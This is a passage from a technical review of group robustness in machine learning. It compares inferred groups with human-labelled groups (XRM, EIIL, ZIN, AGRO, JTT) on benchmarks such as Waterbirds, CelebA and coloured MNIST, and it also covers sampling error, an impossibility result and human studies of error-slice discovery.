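If a method can assign validation images to groups, it can choose its settings using the worst accuracy on those groups instead of the human-labelled score. GramClust does this by placing each validation image in one of the clusters it found in the training data. On CelebA, settings chosen this way gave a worst-group accuracy of 80.3%, compared with 77.9% for the inherited settings. On Waterbirds, both gave 85.3%.

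The CelebA result does not show that inferred groups are better than human labels for tuning. The inherited settings suited Group DRO with human-labelled groups, and nobody had tuned them for GramClust's clusters. The scores also varied by about two points between runs, nearly as much as the difference. A fair test would run the search for GramClust's settings twice, once with each kind of validation group.

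In Pezeshki and colleagues' ERM experiment, the three searches differed only in the validation groups. Compared with choosing by class, choosing by human groups raised the average score over the four datasets by 2.9 points, and choosing by XRM's groups raised it by about 0.7, roughly a quarter as much. On CivilComments, choosing by XRM's groups lowered the score, but the score there had a standard deviation of 9.8 points across runs.

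Garg and colleagues use the tree's own branches. Their pseudo worst-group accuracy sorts validation images into the nodes of the tree's second round, whatever its final depth. If a tree grown for $t$ rounds sends image $i$ to leaf $\hat\ell_i$, the image's group is

$$a_i = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat\ell_i}{2^{\,t-2}} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. In a three-round tree for Waterbirds, leaf 5 belongs to group 2, the "easy" waterbird node. The pseudo score is the lowest accuracy in any of the four groups. Using second-round nodes keeps the groups from becoming too small as the tree grows.

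This score can miss a failure that human labels would expose. The leaf also determines the predicted class, so all the images in a group have the same prediction. Accuracy within the group is then the share of those predictions that are correct, whereas ordinary group accuracy is computed over images that share a true label. Suppose a tree sends 60 of 100 waterbirds on land to the easy landbird node, along with 900 landbirds. That node's accuracy is 900 out of 960, or 94%, although the tree classified only 40% of the waterbirds on land correctly.

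The pseudo score often rises and falls with the true score. Garg and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the two during training. A correlation of 1 means that both scores rank all the versions of the model in the same order. The table also gives the average scores after the second round.

| Dataset | Rank correlation | Pseudo score, validation | True worst-group accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
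| Waterbirds | 0.87 | 82.1% | 87.8% |
| CelebA | 0.92 | 70.2% | 86.1% |
| Coloured MNIST, five classes | 0.90 | 79.2% | 72.3% |
| MNIST with few eights | 0.43 | 78.1% | 94.4% |

The low correlation in the last row fits the method's known weakness. ERM already classifies most of the rare eights correctly, so its mistakes are a poor guide to which images are eights. The high correlations may partly reflect early training, when both scores improve simply because the model is learning the task. A more relevant test is choosing the depth, and on average the pseudo score identifies the better one for all four datasets, since both scores are higher after two rounds than after three.

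The two scores agree much less in their levels. The trees score higher on coloured MNIST than on CelebA by the pseudo score, but almost 14 points lower by the true score. The pseudo score can therefore help choose between versions of one model, but it should not replace the test when comparing different methods.

### Why an oracle is not a ceiling

Group DRO with human labels may not be an upper bound on the performance of methods without them, although Liu and colleagues assume it is. The best possible method with labels can't be worse than the best possible method without them, because it can ignore the labels. But Group DRO is only one way of using the labels, and it isn't guaranteed to be the best.

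Han and Zou's table includes SSA, a method that trains on a small human-labelled set to predict the spurious attribute, then labels the remaining images itself. SSA scored 89.8% ± 1.3 on CelebA, above the 87.2% ± 1.6 of Group DRO, which had human labels for every training image. The error ranges overlap, so this does not establish that SSA is better. On Waterbirds, Group DRO was ahead by 0.9 points. The results are consistent with the two methods being of similar quality, with neither setting an upper limit on the other's score.

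Group DRO can fall short of the bound because a low training loss does not guarantee accuracy on new images, especially for a group as small as the waterbirds on land. Its score also depends on its settings, as the range of scores across papers shows.

Correct labels can make a method worse. In *Just Mix Once*, Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues (2022) replaced JTT's error set with the true minority images. They did the same for their own method, which mixes minority and majority images of the same class instead of repeating the minority images.

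| Method | Source of the minority set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Model's errors | 86.7% | 82.8% |
| JTT | Human labels | 75.9% | 57.2% |
| Just Mix Once | Model's errors | 88.5% | 84.4% |
| Just Mix Once | Human labels | 86.1% | 85.6% |

Giannone and colleagues attribute JTT's drop to repeating the minority too many times. This could reverse the spurious correlation, as with the purified error set on Waterbirds. If JTT repeated each blond man and non-blond woman in CelebA 50 times, 0.6% of the women in the resulting data would be blond, compared with 51% of the men.

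The same labels hurt the performance of Just Mix Once much less, and on CelebA they improved it slightly. An "oracle" score therefore depends on both the labels and the algorithm. The difference in scores between human and inferred groups under one algorithm is still worth reporting, as long as readers don't mistake it for the gap to the best achievable result.

### How much can 180 photographs show?

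Even a well-matched comparison can be too imprecise to rank two methods. *ExMap* (2024) and *HSFM* (2026) count only 180 photographs of blond men among the 19,962 in CelebA's test set. Methods usually have their lowest accuracy on this group, and one more misclassified photograph lowers it by 0.56 percentage points.

If a model's long-run accuracy on such photographs is $p$, its score on a random sample of $n$ has a standard error of

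$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For $p = 0.894$ and $n = 180$, the standard error is 2.3 points, so a 95% interval extends about 4.5 points in each direction. GIC's 89.4% is compatible with a long-run accuracy from about 85% to 94%.

Two models tested on the same photographs share some of this luck, so comparing them image by image is more precise. Suppose one model classifies 162 blond men correctly and another 157, a gap of 2.8 points, similar to the one between SSA and Group DRO. If they disagree on 15 photographs, the first model is right on ten of them and the second on five. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. Even if they disagreed on only five photographs and the first model was right on all of them, the probability would be 6%, so a lead of five photographs is never strong evidence by itself.

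Published error ranges usually leave this uncertainty out. Sohoni and colleagues, for example, train each method on CelebA five times with different random seeds and calculate a 95% interval from the spread of the scores. This interval measures how much the result changes with retraining. Every run is tested on the same 180 photographs of blond men, so more runs cannot show whether those photographs are unusually easy or hard to classify. Han and Zou's range of ± 0.2 points for GIC is less than half the change in accuracy from misclassifying one more of these photographs.

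Sampling error also affects tuning. CelebA's validation set contains 182 blond men, so a search over many settings may select one that scored well on them by chance. *HSFM* also uses a smaller version of CelebA with 100 test images per group, for which the standard error at 90% accuracy is 3 points. Garg and colleagues allow for sampling error when deciding how deep a tree should grow, accepting a drop in the pseudo score if it is within 1.96 standard errors.

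Taking the minimum over groups biases the score downward. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% on every group and each group has 180 test images. Some groups will score below 90% by chance, and the worst-group score is the lowest of these. It would average about 87.7% with four groups and about 86% with 16. A finer grouping can therefore make the same model look less robust without revealing any real weakness.

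### A ranking that depends on the grouping

Larger test sets would reduce these errors, but researchers would still have to choose which groups to test. An invented example shows how much that choice can matter. Suppose a test set contains 200 photographs of blond people, and two models classify them as follows.

| Blond people in the test set | Photographs | Model A correct | Model B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
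| Long-haired women | 160 | 152 | 150 |
| Short-haired women | 20 | 12 | 18 |
| Short-haired men | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Long-haired men | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 181 | 183 |

When the results are grouped by gender, model A gets 164 of 180 women right (91.1%) and 17 of 20 men (85%). Model B gets 168 women right (93.3%) and 15 men (75%). Model A's worst-group accuracy is ten percentage points higher.

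When the people are grouped by hair length, model A gets 157 of the 165 with long hair right (95.2%) but only 24 of the 35 with short hair (68.6%). Model B gets 153 of those with long hair right (92.7%) and 30 of those with short hair (85.7%). Model B's accuracy on its worse group is now 17 points higher than model A's, although the photographs and predictions have not changed.

Model A does poorly on short-haired women. They make up more than half of the short-haired group but only a ninth of the women, so grouping by gender hides the model's errors on them among its many correct answers for long-haired women. Model B does poorly on long-haired men, who are a quarter of the men but only 3% of the long-haired group, so grouping by hair length hides its errors.

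The models are still tied when all four combinations of gender and hair length are used as groups. Model A's worst group is short-haired women and model B's is long-haired men, both at 60%. Model B's figure is based on five photographs, so one more correct answer would have raised it to 80%. The gender comparison is also fragile, since model A's lead there comes from two men.

The example resembles the disagreement over GIC. If GIC groups people partly by hair length, as Han and Zou suggest, a classifier trained on its groups might behave like model B. The standard CelebA test would measure its weakness on men but not its strength on short-haired women.

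### Scoring every model on every grouping

A paper could reveal such cases by reporting every model's worst-group accuracy on every grouping in the comparison. The table below shows these accuracies for the invented example.

| Model | Average | Worst group by gender | Worst group by hair length | Worst group by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90.5% | 85.0% | 68.6% | 60.0% |
| B | 91.5% | 75.0% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

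A real version of the table would have rows for ERM, the oracle and each method with inferred groups. Its columns would include the human-labelled groups and at least one inferred grouping. If one model led in every column by more than the sampling error, nobody would need to decide which grouping was right. If the ranking changed between columns, readers could see which groups each model performed poorly on.

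Results on skin photographs come close to a fair comparison. Garg and colleagues report how well each method separates malignant from harmless lesions in two subsets, lesions without a coloured patch and lesions that doctors diagnosed from a tissue sample. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random harmless one. Group DRO, trained with human labels for the patches, scored 0.923 on the first subset and 0.875 on the second. GEORGE scored 0.912 and 0.876. Group DRO's advantage on the subset defined by patches disappeared on the tissue-sample subset, though GEORGE's lead of 0.001 there is too small to count as a reversal.

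The weakness of this proposal is that a method could supply groups that make its results look better. Model A made 19 errors in 200 photographs. Someone who had seen the errors could divide the photographs into two groups of 100, with nine errors in one and ten in the other, and report a worst-group accuracy of 90%. A critic could put the 19 misclassified photographs in a separate group and report 0%.

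Researchers should therefore fix every grouping before they test any model, including the number of groups and their minimum size. They should also infer the groups with a model that is not in the comparison, because a model's own groups can hide its errors, as the pseudo worst-group accuracy did in the waterbirds-on-land example. That model should preferably have a different backbone, since two networks with the same pretraining may miss the same features.

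## Can inferred groups be better than human-defined ones?

On the standard benchmarks, a robustness method usually does about as well with inferred groups as with human-labelled ones, or somewhat worse. The clearest exception is Coloured MNIST, the simulated dataset of red and green digits. Pezeshki and colleagues found that Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 10.1% when trained with the dataset's own environment labels and 69.7% when trained with groups from XRM, which sorts images by the mistakes of two deliberately biased networks. Because some labels are flipped, a classifier that relies on digit shape can reach at most 75%, so XRM's groups brought most of the possible improvement.

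The other downstream algorithms gained almost as much. Reweighting rose from 10.3% to 69.4%, and subsampling from 9.9% to 65.2%.

### Why the supplied environments did not help

Colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training environments, but not in the test data. The table shows how accurate a classifier would be if it used only colour, and how accurate it would be if it used only shape.

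| Part of the data | Colour only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied environment 1 | 80% | 75% |
| Supplied environment 2 | 90% | 75% |
| Images whose colour matches the label | 100% | 75% |
| Images whose colour does not match the label | 0% | 75% |
| Test data | 10% | 75% |

With the supplied environments, the colour classifier gets at least 80% accuracy in every group and the shape classifier gets only 75%. Group DRO is therefore correct to select colour by its standard of worst-group accuracy, but it then fails the test. XRM splits the images by whether colour matches the label, and Pezeshki and colleagues report that it did so perfectly. The colour classifier gets 0% in the group where colour and label don't match, so Group DRO selects shape.

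The same reasoning applies to any set of groups. If colour agrees with the label in a share $r_g$ of group $g$, and a mixture of the groups gives that group the weight $q_g$, then colour agrees with the label in a share

$$r(q) = \sum_g q_g \, r_g$$

of the mixture. This is a weighted average, so it can't fall below the smallest $r_g$. With the supplied environments it stays between 80% and 90%, and colour beats shape in every mixture. With XRM's groups it can take any value from 0% to 100%, including the 10% of the test data.

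The problem did not show up in the validation data either, because Pezeshki and colleagues used the same two environments for validation as for training. The original experiments in *Invariant Risk Minimization* had used the test environment to choose settings. But better validation groups alone would not have been enough, since ERM scored only 11.3% with settings chosen using XRM's groups.

### The same labels with a different algorithm

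The supplied environment labels help an algorithm that compares environments. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method the dataset was built for, can discard colour because colour's link with the label changes from 80% to 90% between environments, while shape's link stays the same. Creager and colleagues compared IRM using the supplied labels with EIIL, which here passed its inferred environments to IRM.

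| Method | Environments | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 13.8% ± 0.6 |
| IRM | Supplied | 65.5% ± 2.3 |
| EIIL | Inferred | 68.4% ± 2.7 |

The 10.1% therefore comes from using these labels with Group DRO, not from the labels alone. IRM's score may overstate its performance, because Creager and colleagues reused settings from earlier work where they could.

EIIL's lead of 2.9 points is the earlier evidence that inferred environments can beat supplied ones on this dataset. Creager and colleagues attribute the lead to how much the relationship between colour and label differs between environments. In the two supplied environments, 10% and 20% of green digits have the label 1, compared with 90% and 80% of red digits, respectively, so the average difference between environments is 0.1. Splitting the images by whether colour matches the label would raise that difference to 1, the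 maximum.

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this contrast to matter. For linear models and normally distributed data, it defines $\gamma$ as a measure of how much the average values of the spurious features differ between environments when the stable features are the same. If $\gamma$ is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the stable features. In one of the settings analysed, the number of examples needed is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, so a few very different environments can help more than many similar ones.

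If that rule held for coloured MNIST, raising the difference from 0.1 to 1 would cut the number of examples needed by a factor of 100. The dataset has tens of thousands of images, which may be enough for IRM even with the weaker contrast. That would explain EIIL's small advantage, which is also uncertain because the error ranges overlap. *Continual Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) also found that EIIL's environments can improve on the hand-crafted ones, but in a rerun in *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022), EIIL led IRM by only 0.8 points.

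### A better human label

A person who knew that colour was the shortcut could have recorded colour instead of the environment. Han and Zou did this in their version of coloured MNIST, where each group combines a class label with a colour. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.8% with these human-defined groups, almost exactly the same as with XRM's groups.

The two versions of the dataset differ in other ways. For example, Han and Zou's validation set has equal numbers of red and green digits for each label, so a classifier that relied on colour would do badly on it. But the training groups alone are enough to make a classifier trained with Group DRO rely more on shape than on colour. So XRM's large advantage seems to come from which human label was chosen rather than from a general weakness of human labels.

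Another experiment by Pezeshki and colleagues supports this reading. In the Dominoes datasets, each image has a handwritten digit in its top half and a picture of clothing or a vehicle in its bottom half. The digit matches the label in 99% of the training images and half of the test images, and the human-defined groups are based on whether it matches. With clothing, Group DRO scored 86.7% with XRM's groups and 85.3% with the human-defined ones. With vehicles, the scores were 68.8% and 69.4%. XRM has no clear advantage in these datasets, where the human-defined groups capture the shortcut.

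People can easily choose the wrong attribute in practice. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that was more accurate for one sex than the other. Rebalancing the data by sex did not fix this. Researchers later found that chest drains and ECG wires appeared at different rates in images of men and women, and that the model used them as signs of disease. When the researchers balanced the test data for these objects, the model was equally accurate for both sexes.

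Alloula and colleagues imitated this situation in four image and text datasets. In their training data, the shortcut agrees with the label for 95% of examples in one subgroup and 80% in the other. Reweighting the subgroups can't bring the agreement below 80%, just as with the supplied environments in coloured MNIST. Across these datasets and four training methods, some choices of groups made the model less robust than ordinary training did. They conclude that training on a different set of groups is sometimes the best way to improve results for a given set.

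That conclusion weakens the case for requiring training groups to match the test groups. It does not show that an algorithm will find better groups, because Alloula and colleagues built their groups from known attributes or at random.

### One dataset in an average of seven

XRM's higher average performance depends on coloured MNIST. Over the seven datasets that Pezeshki and colleagues tested, Group DRO averaged 78.1% with XRM's groups and 70.1% with human-defined ones. Without coloured MNIST, the human-defined groups have the higher average, both with Group DRO and with the other two training methods.

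| Training method | Human, all seven | XRM, all seven | Human, without coloured MNIST | XRM, without coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 70.1% | 78.1% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Reweighting | 68.6% | 75.4% | 78.3% | 76.4% |
| Subsampling | 65.8% | 70.8% | 75.1% | 71.7% |

With Group DRO, XRM's average lead over human-defined groups depends on coloured MNIST, where a 59.6-point difference adds 8.5 points to the average, more than the whole lead. The other six datasets still support the weaker claim that XRM's groups can do nearly as well as human ones, since they came within about half a point on average without anyone labelling groups for training or validation.

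Waterbirds is the strongest remaining case for XRM, because its human labels describe the shortcut and Group DRO still did 1.6 points better with XRM's groups. Tuning could account for that lead, since Group DRO with human labels has scored higher than either result in other papers.

Pezeshki and colleagues found more mixed evidence in DomainBed, a suite of benchmarks that tests a model on a kind of image missing from its training data. They trained CORAL on five of these benchmarks, including PACS. On three of them, worst-case accuracy was higher with XRM's environments than with the human-defined ones, by at most 1.2 points. On DomainNet, which has six styles of image and 345 classes, worst-case accuracy was lower with XRM's environments, and average accuracy was 35.9%, compared with 42.0% for the human-defined ones. XRM's two environments may be too few to represent six styles.

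### Do useful groups depend on the model?

Pezeshki and colleagues also give a general argument for inferring groups. They point out that different models rely on different spurious correlations, so group labels help only if they expose the patterns that mislead the model being trained. Some of these patterns may be invisible to people. For example, image changes too small for people to notice can change a network's answer. If this argument is right, no single set of human labels can be best for every model, and an algorithm that analyzes the model's own mistakes has an advantage over a person labeling the photographs.

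The results on coloured MNIST support part of this argument. The same environment labels helped IRM but not Group DRO, so their value depends on the learning algorithm. Changing what EIIL's reference model had learned also changed whether the inferred environments helped, which is further evidence. But neither result involves a pattern that people can't see. The digits' colour is visible, and a person who knew the purpose of the labels could have recorded it.

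Researchers could test this argument by inferring groups with two different networks and then training both networks on both sets of groups. If the argument is right, each network should do better with the groups inferred from its own mistakes. Roburin and colleagues' results on Waterbirds give some reason for doubt, since a ResNet-50 classifier did better with groups inferred from another network's features than from ResNet-50 features. However, they clustered features rather than mistakes, so their experiment did not test the argument directly.

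A group can also cause a model to learn the wrong thing, and the model's mistakes do not reveal this. If the easily learned feature should determine the answer, a method that treats it as a shortcut will train the model to ignore it.

### When identical data need opposite answers

Lin and colleagues built a version of coloured MNIST in which this happens. Its stable feature is colour, rather than shape as in the usual version. The label follows the colour, with 15% of labels flipped, and the shape then follows the label. The table shows how often each feature agrees with the label in the training data.

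| Version | Feature | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape is stable | Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Shape is stable | Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| Colour is stable | Shape | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Colour is stable | Colour | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The stable feature is easy to recognise from environment labels because its percentage doesn't change between environments. The two versions are identical once those labels are removed. In each, both features agree with the label in 63.75% of the pooled images, only shape in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. Even with perfect counts of these combinations, an algorithm that sees only the pooled images couldn't determine which version it was given.

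At test time, the unstable feature agrees with the label in only 10% of images. Lin and colleagues tested four methods on both versions, including learning from failure (LfF), which gives more weight to examples that a biased network gets wrong.

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
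| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Results with EIIL's inferred environments were 0.8 points higher than with the supplied ones when shape was stable, but 66.9 points lower when colour was stable. Only IRM did well on both versions.

A short calculation shows why the other methods could not. Since the pooled data are the same, each of these methods should learn the same classifier from both versions. Suppose the classifier follows shape in a share $t$ of the images where shape and colour point to different labels, and follows both features where they agree. Its test accuracy is then

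$$A_{\text{shape stable}} = 0.10 + 0.65\,t, \qquad A_{\text{colour stable}} = 0.85 - 0.75\,t.$$

Raising $t$ improves one score and lowers the other. The best score such a classifier can guarantee on both versions is about 45%, at $t \approx 0.54$.

The measured scores fit these formulas closely. Based on the scores on the shape-stable version, the formulas predict 80% for ERM, 72% for LfF and 19% for EIIL on the colour-stable version. The measured scores were 80.1%, 74.2% and 17.8%. The formulas would predict only 20% for IRM, but it reached 84.7% because the environment labels let it learn a different classifier from each version.

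Pezeshki and colleagues ran ERM and XRM with Group DRO on the same two versions and on a second pair of versions that are also identical once pooled. In the second pair's pooled data, shape predicts the label better than colour.

| Stable feature | Better predictor in pooled data | ERM | XRM with Group DRO | Stable feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Colour | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Colour | Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |
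| Shape | Shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour | Shape | 75% | 40% | 75% |

XRM does better than ERM whenever shape is the stable feature, and worse whenever colour is. ERM averages 66% over the four versions, and XRM averages 62.5%. XRM's advantage on the usual version therefore comes from its assumption that the harder feature is the one to keep, which is correct for that version.

Some of these scores are hard to explain if the training data were identical. By the formulas above, XRM's 71% in the first row implies about 15% in the second, not the reported 57%, and ERM's 85% in the second row implies 10% in the first, not the reported 37%. The runs probably differed in something else, such as their settings. Lin and colleagues' experiment is cleaner evidence, but the order of the two methods here agrees with it.

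### The impossibility result

Lin and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond coloured digits. They assume that the data come from a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and random noise. The stable features are the direct causes of the label, because the way they determine the label stays the same when something else changes. Other features related to the label are spurious.

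Suppose an algorithm has the exact joint distribution of inputs and labels, pooled over all environments. Lin and colleagues show that some other causal model produces the same distribution but has different stable features, including at least one that is spurious in the true model. More data of the same kind can't help, because the algorithm already has the entire distribution.

The result rules out a method that finds the stable features whatever process produced the data, but a method can still succeed on a particular dataset if its assumptions hold there. XRM and EIIL both rely on a network learning the spurious feature first, which is reasonable when that feature is the background behind a bird. The assumption would be wrong for a classifier that separates ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Colour is easy to learn there, but it is also the right feature to use, even if most of the ripe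 tomatoes in the training set have the same shape.

The data alone aren't enough to distinguish the bird problem from the tomato problem. Somebody has to decide which feature is spurious, or choose a method with a built-in assumption about it. A researcher who runs XRM without any group labels has still made this judgement by choosing XRM.

### What extra information can settle the question?

Environment labels can supply the missing information if the environments differ enough in their spurious correlations. Lin and colleagues propose a weaker requirement with their method, ZIN, which uses an additional variable $Z$ recorded with each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. ZIN learns a function $\rho$ that assigns examples to environments using only $Z$, and searches for the assignment that best exposes features whose link with the label changes across environments.

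Two conditions determine whether this works. Write $H(Y \mid X)$ for the uncertainty about the label $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known, $X_v$ for the stable features and $X_s^k$ for the $k$-th spurious feature. The conditions are

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho,$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \geq C > 0 \quad \text{for each } k \text{ and some } \rho.$$

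The first condition is that $Z$ adds no information about the label once the stable features are known. The second is that, for every spurious feature, some division of the data based on $Z$ reveals that the feature's link with the label is unstable. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, ZIN finds the stable features if both conditions hold. ZIN leaves out some stable features if the first condition fails, and keeps some spurious ones if the second fails.

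Inputs and labels can't take the place of $Z$. If the division can depend on the label, it can put every example with label 1 in one environment, and the environment then reveals the label even when the stable features are already known. EIIL can do this because it assigns each training example to an environment separately.

The first condition also explains why XRM's split suits only one of the two versions of coloured MNIST. When shape is the stable feature, the split, which records whether colour matches the label, gives no further information about the label once shape is known. When colour is stable, colour and the split together determine the label, so a green digit has the label 0 if it is in the "match" environment and 1 if it is in the other. Pezeshki and colleagues accept that XRM needs a condition of this kind, and they note that checking it requires knowing the stable feature,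 which the method is supposed to help find.

ZIN provides another example in which learned environments beat human-made ones. Lin and colleagues trained models to predict the prices of houses built between 1900 and 1950 and tested them on newer houses. For IRM, they divided the training houses by hand into five ten-year periods, while ZIN learned its own division from the year of construction. The worst mean squared error on the newer houses was 0.68 for IRM and 0.48 for ZIN. But the two methods differ in more than their environments, and in both cases a person chose the year of construction as the variable to use.

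A person's choice of variables made a large difference in a test on CelebA. The task was to predict smiling in data where it was correlated with gender. ZIN had no gender labels but could use other annotations, such as whether the person in the photo was young or wore glasses.

| Method | Extra information | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 47.6% |
| EIIL | None | 50.5% |
| ZIN | One other annotation | 47.6% |
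| ZIN | Four other annotations | 63.5% |
| ZIN | Seven other annotations | 67.3% |
| Group DRO | Gender | 58.1% |
| IRM | Gender | 75.0% |

With seven annotations, ZIN did better than Group DRO but worse than IRM, both of which used the gender labels. The seven annotations were also human labels, and one of them was high cheekbones. Smiling may make cheekbones look higher. If so, the label affects this annotation, which violates the first condition. ZIN's good result suggests that it can tolerate some violation, but does not show how much.

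Lin and colleagues found a clearer violation when they used satellite data to classify land cover, such as grassland. They trained on places outside Africa and tested on places in Africa. ZIN reached 66.1% when it used location as the extra variable and 62.5% when it used climate, while EIIL reached 64.8% with no extra variable. They think ZIN scored lower with climate because climate directly helps to predict land cover. Recognising this requires knowing how climate and vegetation are related, which can't be learned from the pooled satellite data and labels.

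## When must people be able to recognise the groups?

Somebody has to decide which features a classifier should ignore, but that person does not necessarily need to see the inferred groups. Whether people must be able to recognise the groups depends on what the groups are used for. Researchers use them to train a model, to tell people where it fails, and to check how it treats a particular population, such as women or Muslims. Groups that work well in training can be useless for the other two purposes.

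### Training a model

A training algorithm needs only a group number or a weight for each example. Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, did without groups altogether. Their method, ARL, trains a classifier with settings $\theta$ against an adversary with settings $\phi$:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \sum_{i} \lambda_\phi(x_i, y_i)\,\ell(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

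The adversary computes each example's weight $\lambda_\phi$ from its input and label, and is trained to increase the weighted loss. Every weight is at least 1, and examples that resemble the classifier's mistakes get larger weights, without anyone having to say what those examples have in common.

XRM's groups didn't need to be recognisable either. On Waterbirds they led to a far more robust classifier than ERM did, and no step of the method required a person to look at them.

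People can still catch mistakes by looking at the groups. Paranjape and colleagues object that because ARL weights single examples, researchers can't analyse patterns in the errors afterwards. When their own method, AGRO, found 500 groups in CelebA, one small group showed a celebrity with ginger hair. The dataset labels this person blond, so the model's correct answer, "non-blond", counts as an error. A person could see at a glance that the label is wrong and that extra training on this group would teach the classifier the wrong answer.

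### Telling people where a model fails

A developer who wants to collect better data, or to limit where a model is used, needs a description such as "the model misses stop signs in snow". Slice discovery tools look for groups of examples, called slices, that might suggest one. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the task with two requirements. The average loss in a slice $\hat S$ must exceed the overall average by more than a margin $\epsilon$,

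$$\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid \hat S] > \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \epsilon,$$

and the slice must be as coherent as possible, so that people can interpret it.

The developer's description makes a broader claim than this. It covers every image that fits the words, including those the tool left out. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, therefore count a description as correct only if

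$$\text{accuracy}(D) - \text{accuracy}(\Phi) > \tau,$$

where $D$ is the set of all images of an object, $\Phi$ is the set of those that fit the description, and $\tau$ is 20 percentage points in their main analysis.

A slice can meet the tool's requirements while its description fails this test. Suppose a model detects 70% of all giraffes, and also 70% of the giraffes in 200 photographs with trees, so it misses 60 of those 200. A tool that searches for errors might return 20 of the photographs, including 15 of the misses. Everyone would agree that the slice shows giraffes near trees, and the model's accuracy on it is only 25%. But it would be false to say that the model does badly on giraffes near trees, because it detects them as often as it detects giraffes overall.

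Johnson and colleagues measured how often people's descriptions were correct. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs, then used DOMINO and another tool, PlaneSpot, to find 20 slices each. As a baseline, they made 20 more sets of images by drawing randomly from the model's mistakes. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 of the 60 sets without knowing which algorithm had produced them. For each set, they looked at 20 images, described a group on which the model did badly, and marked the images that fitted their description.

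This produced 180 hypotheses, three for each set. To test them, the researchers used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to search for matching images, and checked the results by hand. The success rates cover only the 136 hypotheses for which they found at least 15 matching images.

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
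| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| DOMINO | 73% | 12.9 |

Overall, 51% of the hypotheses were correct. DOMINO clearly helped people, but PlaneSpot's lead over random mistakes was not statistically significant. The success rates depend on the 20-point threshold, since a group on which the model did 15 points worse counts as a false alarm. The three sources still ranked in the same order at every threshold the researchers tried.

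Coherent slices did not lead to more accurate hypotheses. The images from DOMINO and PlaneSpot fitted people's descriptions about equally well, although the tools' success rates differed by 24 percentage points. Across both tools, the correlation between the number of fitting images and the correctness of the hypothesis was 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% overall. The study was too small to rule out a weak link, but a weak link would give little reason to trust a slice for looking coherent.

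Johnson and colleagues suspect the problem arises because the tools search for errors and so collect an unrepresentative sample of a group, as in the giraffe example. The same caution applies to semantic consistency. Even if most of the women GIC placed with the men have short hair, that doesn't show a classifier does badly on short-haired women in general.

People also interpreted the same slice differently. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the tools' 40 slices, including one that showed broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different.

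*HiBug2* (2025) cites this study in arguing that error slices have no ground truth, because people may define and label the attributes of the same data in very different ways. That is a good reason not to treat one person's description of a slice as the correct one, but the descriptions can still be tested. If three people propose three different groups for one slice, testing the model on new images from each group can show whether it does badly on all, some or none of them.

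Many evaluations do not involve people. *CB-SLICE* (2026), for example, scores a method by whether each slice it finds comes mostly from a single known error group. Splitting a known group into several pure slices does not lower this score, and the paper describes such splits as useful because they can reveal more specific failures. But the score does not measure whether a developer would describe the slices correctly, or whether the method would find a failure that nobody had labelled.

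### Recognising members of AGRO's groups

Paranjape and colleagues tested whether people could recognise groups without asking them to describe the groups. They ran AGRO with many more groups than they used in training, so that each had fewer than 100 members. They then took the five groups with the highest error rates from each of MultiNLI, CelebA and SST-2 (film reviews labelled positive or negative). Ten graduate students served as annotators, with three judging each group. Each annotator saw a few members of a group and had to choose which of two further examples also belonged to it, when the other came from a different group.

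The annotators chose correctly 70.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They agreed with one another more than with the correct answers (Fleiss' kappa was 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The two figures together suggest that people sometimes shared a wrong impression. If each answer position was correct about half the time, a kappa of 0.78 means that all three annotators agreed on about 12 or 13 of the 15 groups. With that much agreement, their accuracy could be as low as 70% only if all three chose the wrong example for about three groups. These counts are approximate, partly because no whole number of correct answers out of 45 gives exactly 70.1%.

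The annotators also saw the model's prediction for every example. If only one candidate had the same prediction as the group, they could have chosen correctly without noticing anything else the members shared. These groups were much smaller than the ones AGRO trains on, so we cannot tell from the result whether people would recognise the training groups.

For the two text datasets, annotators also changed a few words in the example they had chosen to try to change the model's prediction. Paranjape and colleagues did not check the edits during the study, and they report examples but no success rate.

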